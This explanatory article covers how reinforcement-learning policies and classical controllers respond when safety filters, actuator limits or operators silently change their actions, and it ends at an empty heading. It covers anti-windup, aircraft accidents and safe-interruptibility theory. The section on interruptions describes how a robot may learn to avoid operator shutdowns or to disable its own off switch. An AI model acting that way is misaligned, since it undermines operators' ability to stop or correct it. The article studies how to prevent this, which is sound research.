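# How learned policies behave when an external filter silently alters their actions

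## What it means to change a policy's action silently

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot under a program's control) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. A chess program plays the move its policy picks, but in a car, a robot arm or a power plant, something usually sits between the policy and the environment, such as a motor's torque limit, code that trims out-of-range numbers, or a human operator who can take over. Engineers also add safety filters, mechanisms outside the policy that replace actions they classify as unsafe. The proposed action, which the policy outputs, can therefore differ from the executed action, which reaches the environment.

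A filter changes a policy's action silently when nothing reports the change. It matters a good deal where the report is missing. The policy may take its own past actions as input when it next acts, and a training algorithm later adjusts the policy from stored experience. Software can pass the executed action to only one of them, or to neither.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The standard model of an agent acting in an environment is the Markov decision process. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods with hard safety guarantees, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. At each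 step the agent observes the state, the policy picks an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and a new state. Control engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant.

The goal is to maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a 100-point penalty for a crash ten steps from now lowers the present return by about 35 points. The value of a state is the expected return from it under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

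Many algorithms have to learn estimates of these values, using a component called the critic. After each step, the critic computes a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, and moves its old estimate Q(s, a) a small way toward it. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the next state's estimated value is 12 and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate rises to 10.18. The action recorded as a determines which estimate changes, so if the policy proposed one action and the environment executed another, the programmer has to decide which one to record.

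Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction they estimate will raise expected reward. In practice, they make an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less probable if it turned out worse.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also sorts algorithms by whose actions they can learn from. On-policy methods need actions that the agent's current policy selected, while off-policy methods can use actions from any source, including human demonstrations. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common on-policy method, and soft actor-critic (SAC) is a common off-policy one. A filter complicates this distinction because the actions it substitutes do not come from the current policy, even if the rest of the training procedure uses only on-policy data.

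### Four ways to change an action

A car's steering command, for example, might run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). *SEO* (2023), a paper on saving energy in neural controllers, describes a filter that uses a car's distance and orientation relative to an obstacle to correct the steering angle when necessary.

Clipping sets an action that exceeds a fixed limit to that limit. For example, if the limit is 1 and the policy outputs 1.4, the wheels turn to 1. Many policies for continuous actions can exceed the limit because they draw from a bell curve, which has no bounds.

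Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. If an obstacle on the right leaves only commands from −1 to 0.3 safe, proposals of 0.8 and 1.4 both become 0.3. Researchers call this merging of different proposals into one executed action "action aliasing". Clipping is projection onto a fixed range. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues note that one may not exist when the actions are discrete. For example, it is hard to say whether "brake" is closer to "change lane" or to "sound the horn".

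With replacement, the executed action no longer has to be close to the one the policy proposed. The filter may draw a command at random from the whole safe range and execute, say, −0.7 in place of 0.8. Or it may hand over to a failsafe controller whose command depends only on the state. When there is no time to compute the full safe range, only the failsafe controller is workable.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the car has five possible commands, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The obstacle makes the last two unsafe. The mask sets their probabilities to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.4, which leaves 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The policy then never proposes an unsafe action, so no action is silently replaced. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues propose a mask that rescales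 the full range to fit the safe one. If the safe range were −0.5 to 0.5, an output of 0.8 would become 0.4. This mask alters nearly every output, including those that were already safe, which again raises the question of what the training algorithm should store.

### How a filter decides what is safe

An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out, so checking only for immediate violations is not enough. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small race-track vehicle that can travel at up to 1.5 metres per second and brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. When the vehicle is half a metre from the barrier and heading straight for it at top speed, it has hit nothing, but it needs more than a metre to brake and cannot turn in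 time. Filters therefore try to keep the system inside a set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, a filter has a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system inside the set, and a rule for intervening.

Methods differ in how they find the safe set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes, for every state, the system's margin from failure at its worst future moment if it acts as well as possible. A state is safe if this margin is not negative. This gives the largest possible safe set, but *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that the computation scales poorly as the number of state variables grows. A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is zero at the edge of a safe set, often a smaller one, and positive inside. The filter requires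 that h never fall faster than a rate α(h), which shrinks to zero at the edge, so the system can approach the edge only more and more slowly. At each moment, the filter executes the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition, which makes it a form of projection. A predictive filter searches at every step for a sequence of actions that begins near the proposed action and ends in a region already established as safe, so it doesn't need to map the whole safe set in advance. If it finds no such sequence, it continues with the previous plan. Shields can instead start from formal rules about what must always or never happen. Software turns the rules into an automaton and checks which actions follow them, though building the automaton is practical only for fairly small, discrete sets of states.

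### Where a change can be hidden

Silently changing an action can make a policy's later inputs wrong if the policy has memory. A policy without memory responds only to the present observation. If it proposed 0.8 and the car turned by 0.3, the next observation still shows where the car is, and the policy needs nothing more if the state is fully observed. Many policies with memory take in the whole history of observations and actions, or a recurrent network's running summary of it, so the designer must choose whether to feed back the proposed action or the executed one. *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that predicts its next internal state from its last action and then corrects the prediction with the new observation. If this agent receives 0.8 when the car executed 0.3, it bases its prediction on the wrong action, and the same error occurs at every altered step. Control engineers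 have long known a related problem, called windup.

The change can also be missing from the training record, which is what the software stores for learning at each step. One example is *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, from the widely used library Stable-Baselines3. For policies that draw actions from an unbounded bell curve, the code sends the clipped action to the environment but stores the unclipped one, along with the probability the policy gave it. *Action Wrappers*, from the documentation of Gymnasium, a standard toolkit for building environments, gives an example in which a program submits the actions 5.0, −2.0 and 0 and the environment executes 1.0, −1.0 and 0. Another Gymnasium wrapper replaces the new action with the previous one with a set probability. PettingZoo, a similar toolkit for several agents at once, emits a warning when it clips, which may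 alert a programmer but does not add the change to the training record.

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a step on which the filter intervenes. All four use the reward and next state that resulted from the executed action.

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | as received | that the action changed, and to what |
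| Adaption penalty | proposed | as received, minus a penalty | what the action changed to |
| Safe action | executed | as received | that the policy proposed something else |
| Both | one entry of each of the two preceding kinds | with and without the penalty | little |

Silent changes are common in practice. Of the 17 general-purpose replacement and projection methods in the survey, five use the naive record, six add a penalty and two store the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, add the filter only after training, or fit none of the categories. Storing the executed action keeps the record accurate, but on-policy learning then has to treat an action the policy did not choose as the policy's own.

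The reward is the last place where the change can show up. An intervention penalty, an amount subtracted whenever the filter steps in, makes the change visible there even if the record shows only the proposed action. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) studies filters under their aerospace name, run time assurance. In its spacecraft-docking task, the penalty is 0.001 per step and the reward for docking is 1, so constant intervention over a full episode of 1,000 steps could cancel the docking reward. Penalties can also grow with the size of the correction. An effort penalty is a less obvious way for the change to affect the reward. The pendulum task in the same study subtracts 0.001 times the square of the torque from each reward. If a policy proposed a torque of 15 and a filter were to cut it to 5, the penalty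 would be 0.225 if calculated from the proposed torque, but only 0.025 if calculated from the executed torque, so in the second case the policy would not be penalized for the excess it proposed.

### When the filter is present

A filter can run during both training and deployment, during training only (for instance, to protect an expensive robot while it explores), or during deployment only, when engineers add it to a finished policy that was trained without it. The schedule determines which kinds of silence are possible. If the filter runs only in deployment and the policy is no longer learning, there is no training record to distort, so a change can be hidden only from the policy's inputs. If the filter runs only in training, every action the deployed policy proposes goes through unchanged, and any harm from the filter is already in the policy's parameters.

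Hamilton and colleagues test for such harm by running the trained policy with and without the filter. If return and success drop sharply without it, the policy shows filter dependence, meaning that it loses its good or safe behaviour when the filter is removed.

### What would count as a yes

People who worry about silent changes tend to have one of three failures in mind, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

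Showing that errors accumulate requires varying how long the filter alters the policy's actions. An experiment could apply the filter for 5, 50 or 500 steps, then remove it from the same physical state each time. If the policy takes longer to recover after longer periods of filtering, something inside it has been building up. An error that is just as large after 5 steps as after 500 has not accumulated. A similar test applies to training, where errors would accumulate in the policy's parameters and the distortion should keep growing for as long as the policy trains behind the filter.

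One sign that a policy is learning to push against the limit would be proposals that move further past it as training proceeds, from 1.4 to 3 to 8, while the executed command stays at 1. Another would be interventions that become more frequent than they do under the same training with the changes reported. The push can also show up as chattering, a rapid oscillation in which the policy repeatedly proposes actions that the filter blocks. A proposal beyond the limit is not evidence by itself, because full lock may be the best command on a sharp bend, and a policy that outputs 1.4 there still gets full lock.

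A silent filter can lead a critic to credit the wrong action. Suppose the policy proposes 0.8, toward the obstacle, but the filter executes 0.3, and the car passes safely and collects its reward. If the training record stores the proposed action, the critic raises its estimate for 0.8. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the filter stays in place. By the usual convention, the environment includes whatever the agent cannot change at will, such as motors and gearing, so a permanent filter is part of the environment and proposing 0.8 really does lead to a safe pass. If the filter is removed, the same estimate is badly wrong. Credit is therefore misassigned only if the estimate disagrees with what follows from the action under the conditions in which the policy will run. Executing 0.8 in a simulator can reveal such a disagreement. Evidence could also come from training runs that differ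 only in which action is stored, if the run with proposed actions ends with the worse policy. Showing that the policy fails without the filter would not be enough, since a policy trained behind a filter may fail simply because it never visited the dangerous states and so never learned what to do there.

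## Saturation and windup in control theory

Control engineers mostly work with policies that do not learn, so an altered action can be hidden only from the controller as it acts. Whether errors then accumulate depends on what the controller stores from one moment to the next and whether the stored quantity fades. Control theory has a fairly complete account of this.

### The proportional-integral controller

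An actuator is the part that carries out a command, such as a motor or a valve, and every actuator has limits. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, write them as a saturation function:

- sat(u) = u_min, if u is below u_min
- sat(u) = u, if u lies between u_min and u_max
- sat(u) = u_max, if u is above u_max

Here u is the proposed action, and sat(u) is the executed action after the hardware clips u to the actuator's limits. An actuator at its limit is saturated, and a larger command has no further effect.

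The controller that most often meets such a limit is the proportional-integral (PI) controller. It computes

u = kp · e + I, where I changes at the rate ki · e.

The error e is the gap between the desired value and the measured one, such as the difference between the speed a driver has set and the car's actual speed. The proportional term kp · e responds to the present error. The integral term I adds up past errors, and the gains kp and ki set how strongly each term counts. Adding a derivative term, which responds to the error's trend, turns PI into PID. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID.

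The integral term removes lasting errors. With only a proportional term, a car on a hill gets extra throttle only while it is too slow, so it stays too slow. With an integral term, the command keeps changing until the error is zero, so the system cannot settle anywhere else. This works only if the actuator follows the command. Once the actuator reaches its limit, the executed action can stay constant while the error persists and the integral term keeps growing, which engineers call windup.

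### How windup delays recovery

Suppose a controller has an integral gain of 0.5 and no proportional term, and its actuator has a limit of 1. If a heavy load holds the error at 1 for 10 seconds, the integral term rises by 0.5 a second, passes the limit after 2 seconds and ends at 5, while the actuator never outputs more than 1.

Then the load disappears and the error turns to −0.5, so the controller should reduce its output. But the integral term falls by only 0.25 a second and takes 16 seconds to drop from 5 to 1. During that time, the actuator stays at full power in the wrong direction. Adding a proportional gain of 1 would shorten the delay only to 14 seconds.

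The delay depends on how long the load lasted, so this is a clear case of accumulation. The last column below shows the effect of back-calculation, a standard correction, with a time constant of 1 second.

| Time with the error at 1 | Integral term at the end, uncorrected | Delay, uncorrected | Delay with back-calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.5 | 6 s | 1.1 s |
| 10 s | 5 | 16 s | 1.1 s |
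| 20 s | 10 | 36 s | 1.1 s |

The example assumes the error stays at −0.5. In a real system, the surplus power would drive the measured value further past its target, making the error more negative and emptying the integral term faster. The overshoot would still be necessary, because only an error of the opposite sign to the one that filled the integral term can empty it.

Åström and Murray simulate this with a cruise control. Five seconds into the run, the car reaches a 6° slope that is steep enough to saturate the throttle. The car slows, then regains speed only gradually because the engine produces little more torque than is needed to counter gravity. At 25 seconds the car is back at its set speed, but the commanded throttle is still above the limit, so the car keeps accelerating at full throttle. It overshoots by a large margin and settles only at about 40 seconds.

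### Correcting the integral term

Methods for preventing this go by the name of anti-windup. The one most widely used in industry, according to Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, is back-calculation, which feeds the difference between the executed and the proposed action into the integral term. At each sampling step k, of length Ts, the controller computes

I(k) = I(k−1) + Ts · [ki · e(k) + (sat(u) − u) / Tt],

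where u is the command from the previous step. If the actuator executed that command in full, the difference is zero and the formula is the ordinary one. If the command was too large, the difference is negative and pulls the integral term down. The tracking time Tt sets how hard it pulls.

With a tracking time of 1 second, the integral term in the example still rises past 1. The error raises it by 0.5 a second, while the correction lowers it at a rate equal to the excess, so the command levels off near 1.5. When the error turns to −0.5, the error and the correction both lower the command, and it drops below the limit after about 1.1 seconds. Spending longer at the limit doesn't increase this delay, because the excess can never be more than ki · e · Tt, here 0.5.

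A shorter tracking time would shrink the excess further, but Åström and Murray warn that measurement noise can then reset the integral term when it should not. A common rule of thumb for PI controllers sets Tt equal to the integral time Ti, which is kp/ki. In simulations where a temporary load disturbed the process, Caparroz and colleagues found that the best Tt was always shorter than Ti. When countering the load required only slightly more than the actuator could give, the best choice was to remove the whole excess in a single step. They note that such an instant reset usually makes a controller worse at following a change in the desired value.

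Conditional integration is a cruder method that switches the integral off at the limit:

- I(k) = I(k−1) + Ts · ki · e(k), if the actuator executed the last command unchanged
- I(k) = I(k−1), otherwise

This rule requires only knowing whether the action changed, while back-calculation also requires the size of the change. But in the example above, the command would get stuck past the limit. The first step past 1 freezes the integral term, and without a proportional term nothing brings the command back below 1, even after the error changes sign. A safer version freezes the integral term only when the error would push the command further past the limit. Caparroz and colleagues propose a hybrid that makes this check first and then applies back-calculation to any remaining excess.

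Engineers usually choose the correction gain by hand. Lawrence and colleagues had a reinforcement learning algorithm tune it together with the gains of a PI controller, and found that this worked only if the controller saturated during training. Without saturation, the gain multiplies a sum of zeros, so changing it has no effect. While the controller is at the limit, the executed action is the same whatever the gain, so the algorithm learns the gain from the steps just after the controller leaves the limit, when the stored differences still affect the command.

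### Which action the controller remembers

Åström and Murray explain that engineers built early controllers without a true integrator by passing the controller's output through a low-pass filter, which computes a running average that favours recent values, and adding the result to the proportional term. The integral term was thus an average of the controller's past actions, and the designer had to decide which actions to average.

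If the filter receives the proposed actions, its output feeds back into its own input and can grow without bound. If it receives the executed actions, it is averaging numbers that never exceed 1, so the result cannot exceed 1 either. In symbols, the second arrangement changes I at the rate (sat(u) − I)/Ti. Since u = kp · e + I and ki = kp/Ti, this is the same as

ki · e + (sat(u) − u)/Ti,

which is back-calculation with the tracking time set to Ti. So for a PI controller, windup comes down to remembering the wrong action.

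The conditioning technique, which Raymond Hanus and colleagues published in 1987, achieves the same result by working backwards from the executed action to the desired value that would have produced it. Suppose the proportional gain is 1, the integral term is 0.8 and the error is 1. The controller proposes 1.8, but the actuator executes 1. An error of 0.2 would have produced 1, so the controller adds 0.2 instead of 1 to its running sum of errors, which keeps the sum consistent with the executed action.

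More advanced controllers often contain an observer, a model that estimates quantities the sensors do not measure. It works by prediction and correction, like a reinforcement learning agent that keeps an internal state:

x̂(k+1) = A · x̂(k) + B · u(k) + L · [y(k) − C · x̂(k)].

Here x̂ is the estimated state and y the measurement. A and B describe how the plant responds to its state and to the action, C relates the state to the measurement, and L sets the strength of the correction. If u is the proposed action instead of the executed one, the term B · u(k) makes the prediction wrong. In their book, Åström and Murray fix this by passing the command through a model of the actuator, so that the observer receives sat(u).

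Without that fix, the error in the estimate can still stay bounded. Suppose that each step's correction removes 20% of the existing error and that each altered action adds 0.5. The error then climbs toward 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Once the actuator executes commands in full again, the error shrinks by 20% at every step. An integrator's error has no such limit because it does not decay by itself. This calculation assumes that every altered action adds the same amount of error, but a wrong estimate can lead to a worse command, which widens the next gap between proposal and execution. A recurrent neural network can have memory that decays, memory that persists, or some of each.

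*A Unified Framework for the Study of Anti-Windup Designs* (1993), by Mayuresh Kothare and colleagues, treats every linear anti-windup scheme known at the time as a special case of one two-step design. The engineer first designs a linear controller as if there were no limits, then adds a correction for the limits. The framework applies to linear controllers of any structure, with any number of inputs and outputs. The controller may store many quantities besides an integral term, and the correction can act on all of them. Two later surveys, *Anti-windup design* by Tarbouriech and Turner and a tutorial by Galeani and colleagues, cover more elaborate corrections, including ones for actuators limited in speed as well as range.

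All of these methods need the executed action, or a model of the limit that is good enough to calculate it. For a valve that opens from 0 to 100%, the model is trivial, so nobody has to measure the executed action. An inaccurate model can still be useful. If the actuator in the earlier example stopped at 0.8 while the correction used a limit of 1, the command would take about 1.9 seconds to come back into range instead of 1.1. If the true limit were 0.2, it would take about 4.3 seconds. Both times are well below 16 seconds, and neither grows with the time spent at the limit.

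A safety filter is harder to model than a valve because its limit can change. In *Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators* (2022), Sabelhaus, Patterson and colleagues built a soft robot limb that bends when electric current heats the wires inside it. One controller sets the limb's position, and a supervisor caps its commands based on the wires' temperature at that moment to keep them from overheating. The supervisor works with any position controller, but one with an integrator could correct for the cap only if it received the executed command or had both the temperature and a copy of the supervisor's model.

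The same correction also works when an operator takes over completely. In Åström and Murray's design, the difference between the operator's command and the controller's own output feeds into the integral term, so the controller's output closely follows the operator's command and the actuator does not jump when automatic control resumes. While an error persists, the controller's output and the operator's command differ by ki · e · Tt, for the same reason that the command in the example levelled off at 1.5 rather than 1.

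### What anti-windup cannot do

Correcting the controller's memory leaves the actuator's limits unchanged. This matters most for unstable plants, which move away from their target unless something keeps pushing them back. For example, suppose a plant's deviation x from balance changes at the rate 2x + u, where u is the actuator's push and can range only from -1 to 1. At x = 0.4 the outward drive is 0.8, which the actuator can overcome. At x = 0.6 it is 1.2, so the deviation grows whatever the controller proposes. The controller can stabilise the plant only from deviations smaller than 0.5.

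Stein (2003), in a lecture on the dangers of controlling unstable systems, gives the general version of this argument. An unstable linear plant whose actuators are limited in range or speed always has states from which no controller can bring it back. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2024) compares an unstable aircraft to a stick balanced on the hand, which a person can save from a small tilt but not from a large one.

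A system can reach the edge of its recoverable region with little warning. Stein simulated a controller for the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings that was about as hard to balance as a one-foot stick. After small commands, the simulated aircraft overshot by about 100% but settled. Larger commands brought the control surfaces, the movable panels that steer an aircraft, to their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than these made the aircraft diverge. Brufani (1997) notes in a Lund thesis, *Manual Control of Unstable Systems*, that high-performance aircraft are typically unstable at the low speeds of take-off and landing, when they also have the least height in which to recover.

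Tyan and Bernstein (1995), in *Anti-Windup Compensator Synthesis for Systems with Saturation Actuators*, take the actuator's saturation limit into account from the start instead of adding a correction afterwards. Their method gives an explicit set of states from which the system is guaranteed to recover.

In experiments on silent changes, a failure at the limit is weak evidence that the controller failed because it wasn't told of the change, since a fully informed controller can also fail there. A fair test would compare two controllers behind the same limit, only one of which receives the executed action.

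### Several actuators at once

With more than one actuator, clipping can change the direction of a command as well as its size. Suppose a drone's controller outputs a command to push 2 forward and 1 to the right, but the drone can supply at most 1 in each direction. Clipping each component separately gives 1 and 1, so the drone moves at 45° from straight ahead instead of 27°. Halving both gives 1 and 0.5, which keeps the direction but leaves half the available sideways push unused.

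In their NASA report *Antiwindup Analysis and Design Approaches for MIMO Systems*, Marcopoli and Phillips (1994) note that engineers often deal with limits in such systems by adding an anti-windup mechanism. If the mechanism only corrects each actuator's integral term separately, the direction will still be wrong and the drone will drift to the right. An uninformed controller has to treat this drift like a gust of wind, although its own forward command caused it.

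### Rate limits and the aircraft accidents

A rate limit caps how fast an actuator can move rather than how far, so it changes the timing of an action as well as its size. Suppose a pilot's stick commands a control surface to swing 20° to each side once a second. The surface would have to reach about 126° a second to follow exactly. If it is limited to 50° a second, it moves back and forth at constant speed, covers 12.5° to each side, and reverses about 0.14 seconds after the command does.

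Pilots naturally respond to a sluggish aircraft by moving the stick further. If the pilot doubles the command to 40°, the surface still swings only 12.5° to each side, because it was already moving as fast as it could, but the delay rises to about 0.20 seconds. Delay is dangerous in any feedback loop because a correction that arrives late enough adds to the motion it was meant to stop. When a pilot's corrections keep an aircraft swinging in this way, engineers call it a pilot-induced oscillation.

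The Swedish fighter JAS 39 Gripen crashed twice during its development, with the same pilot flying both times. The first crash destroyed a prototype during landing on 2 February 1989. Stein, drawing on press reports from before the official conclusions, writes that the control hardware seems to have worked and that the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. The second crash occurred during a flying display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident board SHK, attributes both crashes to faults in the control system.

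On 25 April 1992, a prototype of the American YF-22 fighter began to pitch up and down during a low pass over Edwards Air Force Base in California and hit the runway. Rate limits on its tail surfaces also contributed to the oscillation.

SHK reconstructed the 1993 crash from the flight recorders. The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn and moved the stick right to level the wings, about as far as in practice flights. But the stick started 2° to the right of centre, because an automatic trim function had switched off during the turn and the pilot had to hold the bank angle steady by hand. The same movement therefore took the stick to its maximum, and the aircraft rolled much faster than expected.

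The large command also activated a function that keeps the control surfaces away from the ends of their range. The surfaces then moved in an unusual combination, so a roll command also affected pitch, and for a moment the nose did not drop as the pilot had commanded. This resembles the drone's change of direction, because a limit on one motion disturbed another.

The pilot pushed the stick further forward and to the left to correct. The surfaces were now moving at full speed, and the aircraft's response lagged more and more behind the stick. After a few swings the pilot pulled back hard to level out. Because of the delay, the automatic stabilising system was commanding the same direction at that moment, and the nose shot up. About 2.5 seconds after the roll began, the aircraft was beyond control. The pilot ejected unharmed.

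The pilot could not feel through the stick that the control surfaces had reached a limit. The Gripen had a warning light for this, but the designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to prevent false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. The light came on about when the pilot pushed the stick fully forward to stop the nose rising, and by then the stick no longer had any effect.

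Saab, the manufacturer, had evidence of the danger. In its simulator tests, flying became extremely difficult if the wing surfaces moved at their maximum speed more than about 2% of the time. But the three test pilots whose landings Saab compared all moved the stick less in the simulator than in the air, so the tests understated how much pilots would move it in real flight. One pilot's average stick activity was 2 in the simulator and 11 in the air. The developers also knew that certain stick movements could make the aircraft stall, but had judged that no pilot would fly that way.

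In these accidents, a pilot who had no indication of a limit pushed harder against it, with catastrophic results. They are weaker evidence that telling the pilot about the limit would have prevented the outcome. Two and a half seconds is little time to notice a warning and act on it, and SHK describes the pilot in such an oscillation as a mere machine element in the loop, whose only way out is to let go of the stick. Saab's eventual fix did not depend on warning the pilot. According to FlightGlobal, the new software contained 11 filters that restrict the effect of stick movements as the control surfaces approach their maximum speed, which removes the delay.

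## Theorems on which learning algorithms ignore a changed action and which adapt to it

An altered action can affect a controller with fixed gains only while the controller is acting, but a learning agent also changes its policy over time. If something keeps altering the agent's actions during training, it may learn a policy that accounts for the alterations, or the policy it would have learned without them. Researchers have proved which of these happens for several standard algorithms. The proofs assume that training never ends and that the algorithm is tabular, meaning it stores a separate value for every action in every state.

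### Interruptions by an operator

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out, so the robot may learn to stay inside, although the operator never meant to change its task. For the same reason, a robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it.

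Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. A function I(s) gives, for each state, how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. A fixed interruption policy π_INT then takes over, for example by stopping all movement, and a number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often this happens. If the agent's own policy is π, the executed actions follow

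θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s).

An algorithm is safely interruptible if its policy π still approaches the policy that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. It must therefore ignore interruptions, even where taking them into account would earn more reward.

During learning, θ has to stay below 1, because if the operator stopped the robot every time it went out, the robot could never learn the reward for fetching a box. θ can rise toward 1 if it does so slowly. One schedule that works shrinks both the random exploration rate and 1 − θ in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far.

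Whether an algorithm is safely interruptible can depend on one term of its target. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that both adjust the estimate for the action just taken, Q(s, a), but they adjust it toward different numbers:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the best action a′ in the next state s′
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next

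Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Its target uses the value of the best next action, even when an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa's target uses the value of the forced action, so the algorithm learns the value of the interrupted policy.

An example with a discount factor of 0.5 shows how interruptions can change what Sarsa learns. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 0.9 per step. Moving to a second state gives a reward of 1, as does every later step there, unless an interruption forces an action with no reward. Without interruptions, moving has a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying has a value of 1.8. If the probability of interruption is at least 0.5, the value of moving is at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay.

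A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The variant they call Safe Sarsa draws the next action a′ from the agent's own policy when it computes the target, even if the operator forced a different action. They also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, but which learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. This agent is a counterexample to the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents that learn at once.

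### The Modified-Action Markov Decision Process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this from interruptions to almost any change of action. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process (MAMDP) is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, an action selection function

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this is just π(a|s). They call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. For the car with masked steering commands, the virtual policy is the set of probabilities before masking, and the empirical policy is the set after it.

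The function takes the whole policy as input, so the model is very general. It can describe a supervisor who checks what the policy would do in some other state, or who inspects the activations inside a neural network before letting the agent proceed. It also covers worn motors, exploration noise and the rounding errors from compressing a network to fit a small chip. Ignoring the change is desirable in some of these cases and harmful in others. For example, a robot should probably ignore its operator's overrides when it learns, but it should learn that a certain manoeuvre breaks its arm.

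### Four objectives that come apart

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several definitions of the best policy are equivalent, so it rarely matters which one an algorithm uses. Langlois and Everitt show that the definitions are no longer equivalent once something modifies the agent's actions.

Reward maximisation is the simplest definition. It selects the policy with the highest expected return under the modifications as they are:

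π = argmax over π of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π].

Algorithms that learn only from total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt fully when a filter modifies their actions. Evolution strategies try variants of a policy, measure the total reward of each, and move toward the variants that did better, without tracking which action led to which result. The total reward includes every effect of the modification, so the best-scoring policy is by definition optimal for the modified environment.

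Q-learning aims instead at the Bellman optimality equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)], with π(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a).

Here R(s, a) and the distribution of s′ describe what happens after action a reaches the environment. P_A does not appear in the equations, so they are the same as for an environment where nothing alters the actions. They therefore have the same solution, and the policy acts as though its chosen actions were always carried out. The proof takes two lines, but Langlois and Everitt consider the result one of their more significant ones because it extends Orseau and Armstrong's result from interruptions to changes that depend on the policy in arbitrary ways.

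Sarsa and its relatives solve an equation for the value of a particular policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], with π(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a).

In a MAMDP, this equation is ambiguous because a′ could come from either the virtual policy or the empirical one. If it comes from the virtual policy, P_A again drops out. By a standard theorem, a policy that is greedy for its own values is optimal in the unmodified environment, so this version also ignores the changes. Langlois and Everitt call the corresponding algorithm Virtual Sarsa. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) found that Q-learning ignored changes to the policy while Sarsa adapted to them, and attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa on-policy. Virtual Sarsa counts against that explanation because it learns on-policy but still ignores the changes.

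If a′ comes from the empirical policy, then Q(s, a) is the true value of executing a now and having the filter apply from the next step on. But the policy still picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), as if that action were certain to be executed. Empirical Sarsa, which solves this version, therefore accounts for future changes to its actions but not for a change to the current one.

This mixture can leave the equations with no solution. Suppose there is one state, and γ is 0.9. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with a reward of −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. A filter replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. If the policy always chooses action 1, executing action 3 first would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is better than the 2 from action 1. If the policy always chooses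 action 3, the filter will substitute action 2 next time, so executing action 3 now is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and action 1 is better. If the policy mixes actions 1 and 3, action 3 is still worth more, which pushes the policy back toward always choosing action 3, so an algorithm that pursues this objective has no stable policy to converge to.

Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the unmodified environment, and that Empirical Sarsa converges to a solution of its equations if one exists. All three proofs assume that the environment receives every action in every state infinitely often. Ordinary random exploration does not guarantee this, because the filter may also block exploratory actions.

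### Two ways to avoid interference

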